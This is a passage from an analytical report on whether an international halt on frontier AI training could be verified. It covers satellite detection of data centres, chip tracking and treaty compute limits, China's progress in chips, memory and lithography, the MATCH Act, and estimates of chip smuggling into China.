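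The evidence that satellites can detect data centres as small as 10 megawatts is limited to one open research project, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The economics of cooling towers are a separate reason to expect it to be near 10. Inspectors would also have to visit any ordinary buildings that such a classifier flagged by mistake in a search of a whole country, so the number of these errors matters too.

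Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But nobody was trying to hide the classifier's sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

The satellite detection limit is also measured in electrical power, and the amount of computing that 10 megawatts can support keeps rising. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 10 megawatts would run about 11,600 H100-equivalents. If a later generation of chips were twice as efficient, a site that satellites could only just detect would hold more than 23,000.

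### Following the chips instead of the buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Chips come from a few factories, so every chip starts out somewhere officials can watch. Tracking also works better than searching if developers learn to train one model across many small sites, because no single site would look suspicious.

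Existing chips have already left the factory, so governments would have to begin by asking owners to declare them. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Investigators would then compare the declarations with sales records and search for chips that were sold but not declared. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if countries let the inspectors in.

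A more technical method would verify a chip's location remotely. Servers at known places would send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The method needs new chips or a second processor attached to each old one, so it could not help much with the first count.

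Sales records also have gaps. Nvidia often sells chips to a company that assembles servers and sells those to the final user, and the chips can be resold later. An investigator would have to follow each shipment through several firms in several countries. This should be straightforward for the seven largest owners, since they report to shareholders and have auditors, but much slower for dozens of small cloud companies, some of which have probably resold chips they were not supposed to resell.

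Governments are likely to be harder to deal with than companies. *The Closing Window* warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance, and that armed forces may have large numbers of them in data centres closed to foreigners. Even a government with no hidden chips would have to convince its rival that it had none. But the paper also notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a secret project that recruited the best of them might attract attention. This would help investigators much less if AI systems could do the research.

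For disputed sites, MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty proposes challenge inspections, short-notice visits modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers, and the United States and China would keep watching each other with their own intelligence services. But the council that approves challenge inspections would at first consist of those two countries and would act by unanimous consent, which seems to let either one block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, and the treaty permits sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action, but either government would find it hard to take such steps against the other over a refusal alone.

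### How complete the search has to be

Krueger says the estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips comes from the research team's own analysis. Public data cover far fewer chips. Epoch AI has identified the owners of 78% of the stock and the location of perhaps a quarter. The estimate could still be right, because governments can demand records that researchers never see.

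But finding 99.9% of the stock at the end of 2025 would mean missing no more than 20,200 H100-equivalents, or two sites of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, 300,000 H100-equivalents, is about fifteen times as large. Many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centres that Chinese officials could easily find. The 99.9% estimate therefore seems to depend on Beijing's help, which fits poorly with Krueger's claim that the plan does not require trusting China. American intelligence agencies might be able to find most of those chips without help, but nobody has shown this publicly.

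A hidden 0.1%, or 20,200 H100s, could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, at about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day each. The million that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, nearly three times Nesov's estimate for the largest training run of 2026.

Whether such a run breaks the rules depends on which rules governments adopt. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only four of which specify a limit. MIRI would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, and would set a lower limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ceiling at 10^25. Two other proposals, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, put it at 10^27 and would require a licence above 10^25. The highest limit is thus a thousand times the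 lowest. Here is how long hidden chips would take to reach each one:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 20,200 (0.1% of the 2025 stock) | 1.4 days | 2 weeks | 4 years |
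| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 1 month |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these times. But the table assumes that all the chips work as one cluster, and training would take longer if they were scattered over many sites.

The bottom row is the least realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that each of the five leading developers used between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for research, training and customers combined. A single hidden owner of a million H100-equivalents would be a secret company on the scale of Anthropic, using about a gigawatt of electricity. The million unaccounted for is much more likely to be the sum of many small gaps in the records. The important number is therefore how many hidden chips one project could bring together.

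A project using 8-bit arithmetic would need about 40,000 H100-equivalents to reach a limit of 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is 0.08% of a stock of 50 million. If one project held every missing chip, governments would have to find slightly more than 99.9% of the stock to keep it below the limit, which is almost exactly what Krueger thinks possible. If ten unconnected owners held equal shares of the missing chips, finding 99.2% would be enough.

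About 80 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year, even in 16-bit arithmetic, and no realistic search would find every group of 80. A treaty could overlook some of these small violations in its early years. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above that level, so a secret run of 10^24 would normally produce something far weaker than models already in use. MIRI sets the limit low partly to leave a margin for better methods, but overlooking violations would still become less safe as methods improved.

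The proposals also limit the size of clusters, in some cases to sizes that satellites can't reliably detect. *A Narrow Path* forbids clusters that perform more than 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s, which is close to the smallest size that satellites reliably find. Its licensing rule starts at 10^17, or about 100 H100s, where a site has no distinctive outward signs. MIRI's rule on moving clusters to monitored sites applies above just 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would need five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 FLOP, so no single exempt cluster could break the limit in any useful time. But enforcing the rule would depend almost entirely on declarations, sales records and informants, because a cluster of 17 chips looks like any other server room.

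### The objection that tracking is too intrusive

Many people think a system that tracks chips this closely would itself be dangerous. They objected on these grounds to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Plan A would require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and either government could eventually halt the chips in a data centre remotely. Critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon".

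The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments already regulate many industries this way. His main comparison is with addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers register and accept inspections, pharmacies must show they are secure, and doctors can look up each sale in a database. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional severe shortages, but the rules have not led to general surveillance. Alexander thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and their owners are bigger companies. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, and the chip industry to go from about average regulation to being more heavily regulated than 95% of American industries.

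Plan A would leave most ordinary computers unaffected. An H100 costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices do not contain one. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to link together secretly. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, the plan suggests a tradable cap on output, or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI. Alexander admits that the plan would restrict freedom, because after 2030 it would forbid companies to train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration adopted rules requiring chipmakers to verify who their customers are and how well those customers guard the chips, and that hardly anyone complained.

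Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten were not reassured. One builds home computers from old server hardware, which becomes affordable as it ages, and did not want chips that restrict what their owner can do with them. Another predicted that chipmakers would design products just below the legal threshold, that these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would then widen the rules to cover almost everything. Others answered that AI chips are already very different from graphics cards. That is true in 2026, since large amounts of HBM are easy to recognise, but a rule that gives companies a reason to blur the distinction would probably make it less clear over time.

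Alexander's comparison is persuasive for the big data centres, which hold most of the world's AI chips and already deal with many regulators, but it is weaker for hidden chips. Controls on medicines can be worthwhile even if a few percent of the pills reach the wrong people, whereas a halt might fail if one chip in a thousand went to the wrong project. Finding those last chips would take informants, intelligence work and inspectors inside military bases, so much of the intrusion would fall on governments rather than private citizens.

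Stricter limits would start to affect ordinary institutions such as universities. MIRI's threshold is about $500,000 worth of chips, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. A laboratory with slightly more would have to send its chips to a monitored facility, and inspectors would need a way to check laboratories that said they had less.

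## Estimating when China can make its own advanced chips

The argument for a halt assumes that anyone cut off from suppliers in the United States and allied countries would need many years to replace them. Whether that is true of China depends on how advanced the replacement chips must be. If ASML, TSMC and the Korean and American memory makers all stopped, Chinese factories could keep making AI chips, because China designs and fabricates its own processors, makes some of the memory and packages the result without an EUV machine. It already has a small supply chain for 7 nm chips, but it probably won't have one for leading-edge chips until the late 2030s.

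### What Chinese factories make now

SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

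Large processors are difficult to make on an immature process. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, the share of working dies (the pieces of silicon cut from it) drops exponentially with their size:

share that work = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, then at the same defect rate, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, 18% of 665 mm² dies, and only 12% of 800 mm² dies. The lower yield of large dies is probably why Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm², while the previous Ascend 910C used two of about 665 mm².

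A wafer would then give about 50 working dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make slightly over a million of these in 2026, which would take around 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the real yield, but even at a third of the yield assumed here, SMIC would have plenty of spare capacity. This fits SemiAnalysis' judgement that SMIC is no longer the bottleneck.

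Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The last column below splits that total based on the Ascend 950's rated speed, about half that of an H100.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
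| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that, and would be 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese firms produce, so China's total is probably about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's.

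Forecasts for 2027 vary much more. TrendForce reported a "highly optimistic" case from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is a quarter lower than the figure in that case. Four million chips would equal two to four million H100s, depending on how many were Ascend 960s, the next model, which should be about twice as fast as the 950. Huawei once planned to release the 960 at the end of 2027, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026) reports that a first version is now due in the first quarter of that year.

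Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese HBM alone would be enough for about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under a million in 2028. A constant growth rate between those years would give roughly 340,000 in 2027, plus whatever Huawei makes with slower memory. Most of the difference between 340,000 and four million depends on how much memory Huawei can get.

### Memory is the limiting step

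Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, shortly before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling, the Chinese memory maker CXMT and a much smaller firm, XMC. According to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses, CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. That should rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so each increase mostly affects the following year's output.

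These are plans, and CXMT has fallen behind on at least one. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the company had trouble with HBM3, the memory generation used in most H100s, and postponed it to the second half of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The gap in computing power would shrink much less, from about 200-fold to 100-fold, because Nvidia's chips will do far more computing per gigabyte of memory than Huawei's. By 2028, Huawei's bottleneck would start to shift from memory supply to processor speed, which depends on lithography.

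Huawei plans to get around that with LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of circuits on another and joins them with dense copper connections. Huawei says that folding part of its 2026 phone processor raised transistor density by 54%. The first AI chip to use the method is due in 2030. China has decades of experience in packaging, and American export rules don't cover most of the necessary bonding machines. But a stack works only if both layers work. At the 12% yield for large dies, randomly paired layers would produce a good stack about 1% of the time, so Huawei would have to test dies before bonding them or greatly improve its yields.

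Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes two million memory wafers a month and devotes 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is still only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### What that output could train

Nesov assumes that the largest training run of 2026 will use 200,000 H100s. The Ascend chips that Huawei makes this year with Chinese memory add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents on paper, so halt orders to ASML, TSMC and the foreign memory makers could not, on their own, stop China from building a cluster large enough for that run.

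They could stop China from going much further. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it would need five million H100-equivalents in 2028. A Chinese developer would struggle to get that many from domestic production, because other companies and ordinary users would want the chips too. In the optimistic case for 2030, a single year's output would be more than enough.

The on-paper figures overstate what Huawei's chips can do. Half of this year's chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts, a task that slow memory hinders less than most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia.

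Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. However, distant chips in Huawei's system have to share links that can become congested. The software problems seem likely to cause a delay of perhaps a year or two. Under a halt, Chinese developers couldn't go back to Nvidia, so they would have a much stronger reason to make Huawei's chips work.

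None of this output requires EUV, so for a halt in the next few years, the growth of Chinese HBM production matters more than when China builds its own EUV machine. The timing of that machine matters if the halt is meant to last into the late 2030s.

### From a light source to a production line

News of a Chinese breakthrough in lithography is easy to misread because it can refer to any of four stages of progress. The first is a light source, which only produces the right kind of light. The second is a prototype that combines the source with optics and a moving stage to hold the wafer. The third is a working machine that exposes wafers in a chip factory. The fourth is large-scale commercial use, where factories run many such machines every day and sell the chips.

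China's EUV effort has produced light sources and at least one prototype. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source with an output of 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company said that 90% of the components were Chinese and that the source would reach the market in three to five years. ASML needed 250 watts before its machine was worth buying, and its current sources deliver around 600. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reported in August that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached about 100 watts by a different method.

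China's best-known EUV prototype is in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Engineers finished it in early 2025, partly with components salvaged from old ASML machines, and Reuters revealed it that December. It generates EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), but his confirmation isn't evidence of a new milestone.

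China also has reasons to announce progress early. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean EUV specialist, who suspects that China wants to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Another professor points out that state-funded projects have to show results to keep their funding.

Immersion DUV is further along. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company the next day as Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from leading Chinese lithography start-ups. The company planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. ASML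 delivers roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, so "mass production" overstates the 2026 plan.

The first Aishengna machines are due at SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, for testing on production lines. They reportedly print 28 nm features in a single exposure and can reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published how many wafers the machines expose per hour or how accurately they align successive layers.

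China's domestic lithography machines also depend on foreign parts. Late deliveries of Japanese parts limited this year's output to about five machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the leading domestic machine uses lenses from ZEISS, though ZEISS says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both reports are right, Japan and Germany could still interrupt production of these machines.

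PauseAI, which advocates a halt, still says that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE's DUV machines are "stuck at 28nm" and concludes that SMEE is unable to produce modern AI chips. SMEE's best shipping machine is in fact a 90 nm model, and no factory has ever used the 28 nm one it announced in 2023. But China can make more advanced chips than PauseAI's claim suggests. A machine that prints 28 nm features in one exposure can make 7 nm chips with several exposures, and SMIC already makes 7 nm chips on machines it bought from ASML, as the same PauseAI page mentions further down. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million AI chips this year.

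### A forecast from ASML's history

Low and colleagues try to predict when Chinese lithography machines will reach large-scale commercial use. Their first milestone is Chinese immersion machines making 7 nm chips in volume, and their second is Chinese EUV machines making 5 nm chips in volume. For each, they measure how long ASML or the whole industry took to reach the equivalent point and add that time to a Chinese starting date. Because the choice of starting date is debatable, they make a prediction from each of several dates.

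| Milestone | Period in ASML's or the industry's history | Years | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding (2002) | 2032 |
| | ASML's first commercial DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first machine of the same type (2011) | 2038 |
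| | ASML's machines of 2007 to its first 7 nm-capable model (2015) | 8 | Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
| | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry's EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan (2015) | 2038 |
| | Industry's EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Start of Huawei's serious effort (2021) | 2044 |
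| | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2037 |
| | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2039 |

The DUV dates centre on about 2035. The EUV dates centre on 2038 when calculated from the Shenzhen prototype and on 2041 when calculated from a government plan. Low and colleagues therefore use the mid 2030s as their anchor for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and think any forecast that puts either milestone in the 2020s needs strong justification.

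The forecasts that start from an actual machine are more convincing. SMEE in 2002 is a poor match for the industry of 1988, because it started nearly from scratch and its first project failed to produce a DUV machine, whereas ASML had grown out of work at Philips. The ranges also reflect only disagreement about which years to compare. They don't account for how much faster or slower a Chinese firm might be than ASML, the only precedent for EUV. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that the upper bound could just as well be "never", while another thought that avoiding ASML's dead ends would greatly speed China up.

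The July news changes the DUV forecast only slightly. Low and colleagues, who published in June, expected a Chinese machine comparable to ASML's 2009 model to enter production in 2027. Aishengna began production about a year earlier than that. ASML took six years to get from its 2009 model to one capable of 7 nm, and TSMC was making 7 nm chips in volume three years after that. If China took as long, starting from 2026, it would have a machine capable of 7 nm in 2032 and make 7 nm chips in volume in 2035.

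China could develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did, for several reasons. Its engineers already know that tin works in the light source, whereas ASML tried xenon first. They can also take imported machines apart. People on the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the work would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they invested, while a Chinese state fund has $48 billion to spend and lists lithography among its targets.

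AI is perhaps the most likely reason that China could develop EUV machines faster than ASML's history suggests. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which AI can already help to write, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. ASML had no comparable help in the 2000s. Low and colleagues still expect experiments with real materials to limit the pace, and they do not settle how much difference AI would make. A halt would not remove this help, because existing models would stay available.

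Other considerations point to later dates. Toolmakers improve their machines by seeing how they fail in busy factories, but Chinese chipmakers have mostly preferred to buy lithography machines from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese firms. But they may be able to meet much of that requirement with etching and deposition tools, for which Chinese firms already supply over 40% of the market, and keep importing lithography machines.

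China is also behind in materials. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines need, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Chinese firms have barely started research on EUV photoresist. If China built its own EUV machine before it could make the photoresist, it would still depend on Japan.

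### Why other forecasts sound earlier

In March 2026 Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. His EUV prediction may be consistent with the forecast by Low and colleagues, even though it sounds almost a decade earlier, because ASML's machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. Low and colleagues think the 2025 Shenzhen prototype already resembles ASML's machines of 2006 or 2008, so by the loosest definition China already had a pre-commercial EUV machine when Patel made his prediction.

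Under a stricter definition, "pre-commercial" means matching ASML's first full prototype, from 2010. At ASML's pace, China would do so between 2027 and 2029, which still agrees with Patel. TSMC's 5 nm production came ten years after that prototype, so the same pace would put China's 5 nm production between 2037 and 2039. Differences in what each forecast counts as success could therefore explain the whole gap between Patel's EUV date and the late 2030s.

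Some of the disagreement about DUV is real. Patel's "fully domestic" is a demanding standard, because a machine with German lenses and Japanese parts would fail it, yet he expects China to meet it two to eight years before Low and colleagues expect 7 nm production in volume. The bank UBS expects China to manufacture immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, or by 2028 to 2031, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Part of the difference is that building many machines is easier than making 7 nm chips on them at a profit. The rest is probably because forecasters give different weight to state money and to ASML's example.

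ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If that means China needs that long to catch up, it would do so between 2034 and 2039, close to the dates that Low and colleagues calculated. It could also mean that Chinese technology in 2024 resembled ASML's from 2009 to 2014, which is weaker evidence of when China will catch up. ASML has reasons to claim both a long lead, which reassures its investors, and fast Chinese progress, which is an argument against export controls. The Korean experts Jo interviewed, who sell no lithography machines, doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

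Together, the forecasts suggest that China will have an EUV supply chain around 2038, with a serious chance of the early 2030s if AI or a different light source speeds up the work. They also support MIRI's estimate that a technologically advanced country would need over a decade to copy the whole chain. But that estimate covers leading-edge chips, and a developer willing to use more electricity and chips can train on 7 nm processors.

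### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers are trying to cut off China's supply of the DUV machines it now uses to make advanced chips. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, and can still buy some immersion models under Dutch licences. The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the act would also ban support for machines already delivered. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' machines.

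*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that supporters want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence act and hold a final vote before the holiday recess. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, and the Dutch government rejects the bill as American overreach. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The bill's wording was still under negotiation in late November.

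If the bill passes, it would probably affect AI chip production most by reducing CXMT's output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's current chips need only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity, so SMIC could lose many machines and still make enough processors. CXMT has no such spare capacity, so losing machines there would reduce HBM and AI chip production almost immediately.

Over time, a ban could speed up Chinese toolmaking. ASML repeated its warning about this when it criticised the bill, 凤凰网 reports. Low and colleagues independently treat Chinese factories' willingness to use domestic machines as one of the best indicators of progress, and a ban would leave those factories with little choice. Five to 20 Chinese machines a year could not replace 45 imported ones, so China would probably have fewer AI chips in the late 2020s, but it would probably also have its own immersion machines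 somewhat sooner. That combination would help a short halt but might not help a long one.

### Whether a Chinese supply chain makes a halt impossible

One reading of this evidence is that the West is losing its veto over frontier AI. The United States and its allies can now hold China to a few percent of Nvidia's output. They cannot stop it from training at 2026 scale, or from going well past that by about 2030 if Chinese HBM grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case. They could probably delay this by withholding servicing, photoresist and parts, but each measure gives China a reason to make its own. A halt that relies on denying China chips without its consent is therefore likely to fail years before a Chinese EUV machine is ready.

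On another reading, a second supply chain only adds a few factories for inspectors to visit. China's chain is even more concentrated than the one it would replace. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, which gives Chinese HBM a concentration index of about 8,300, compared with 3,900 for the world market. SMIC dominates China's production of advanced processors, and one state-owned firm is making the new immersion machines. If Beijing joined a halt, inspectors could start with SMIC's advanced lines and CXMT's HBM plants, and China's progress in lithography would matter much less.

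That depends on access, since factory inspections need the host country's consent, according to PauseAI's own list of verification methods. Inspectors would also have to find out who owns what. Huawei has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier, the equipment maker that Yuliangsheng emerged from, but the Financial Times has reported close ties between Huawei and SiCarrier. Huawei's new chip factories would need to be declared as well as SMIC's.

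The second reading is right about the practical work of monitoring, but it depends on an agreement that would be harder to get if the first reading is also right. A joint production stop today would leave American companies with most of the world's AI chips and Chinese customers with around 6%, and Beijing would have to give up the industry that could narrow the gap. Beijing might find the terms fairer once China has more chips, but by then the United States and its allies would have much less to threaten or offer, and inspectors would have far more chips to find.

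## Judging how much smuggling and rented computing get around the controls

American export controls are so far the only large test of governing AI through chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China, but smugglers had probably brought in more than 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chinese companies have also rented a comparable amount of computing power in foreign data centres, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Opponents of a halt cite these leaks as evidence that governments can't control chips well enough, while advocates point to the shortages that Chinese developers report.

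### Four years of changing rules

The United States introduced the controls to stay ahead of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The next month the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the fastest AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, until the department tightened its rules to cover it in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington restricted sales in April 2025, but those chips together had the computing power of only about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

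Washington has changed course repeatedly since then. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In July it lifted the H20 restrictions, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Since 15 January 2026 officials have judged applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen remote users. It also caps sales of each chip to China at half of its American sales. Beijing was again reluctant and asked technology companies to consider Chinese chips first, Asia Times reports.

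The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting chips remained legal for another six months.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling was too small to matter much in 2023. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. By June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist judged that smuggling was significantly undermining the controls, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk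 then extended their work to 2025, and Epoch AI modelled both 2024 and 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Smuggled into China | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips | Hundreds, perhaps a few thousand | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | |
| ChinaTalk, chips | | | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI, chips | | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
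| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

Computing power grew faster than the number of chips because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One was to add up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which allege about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled up the result to include smuggling that nobody noticed. For example, if investigators notice a quarter of the chips, each detected chip represents four. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

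Epoch AI also estimated the total from sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and journalists have found dozens of dealers. It multiplied the likely number of dealers by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

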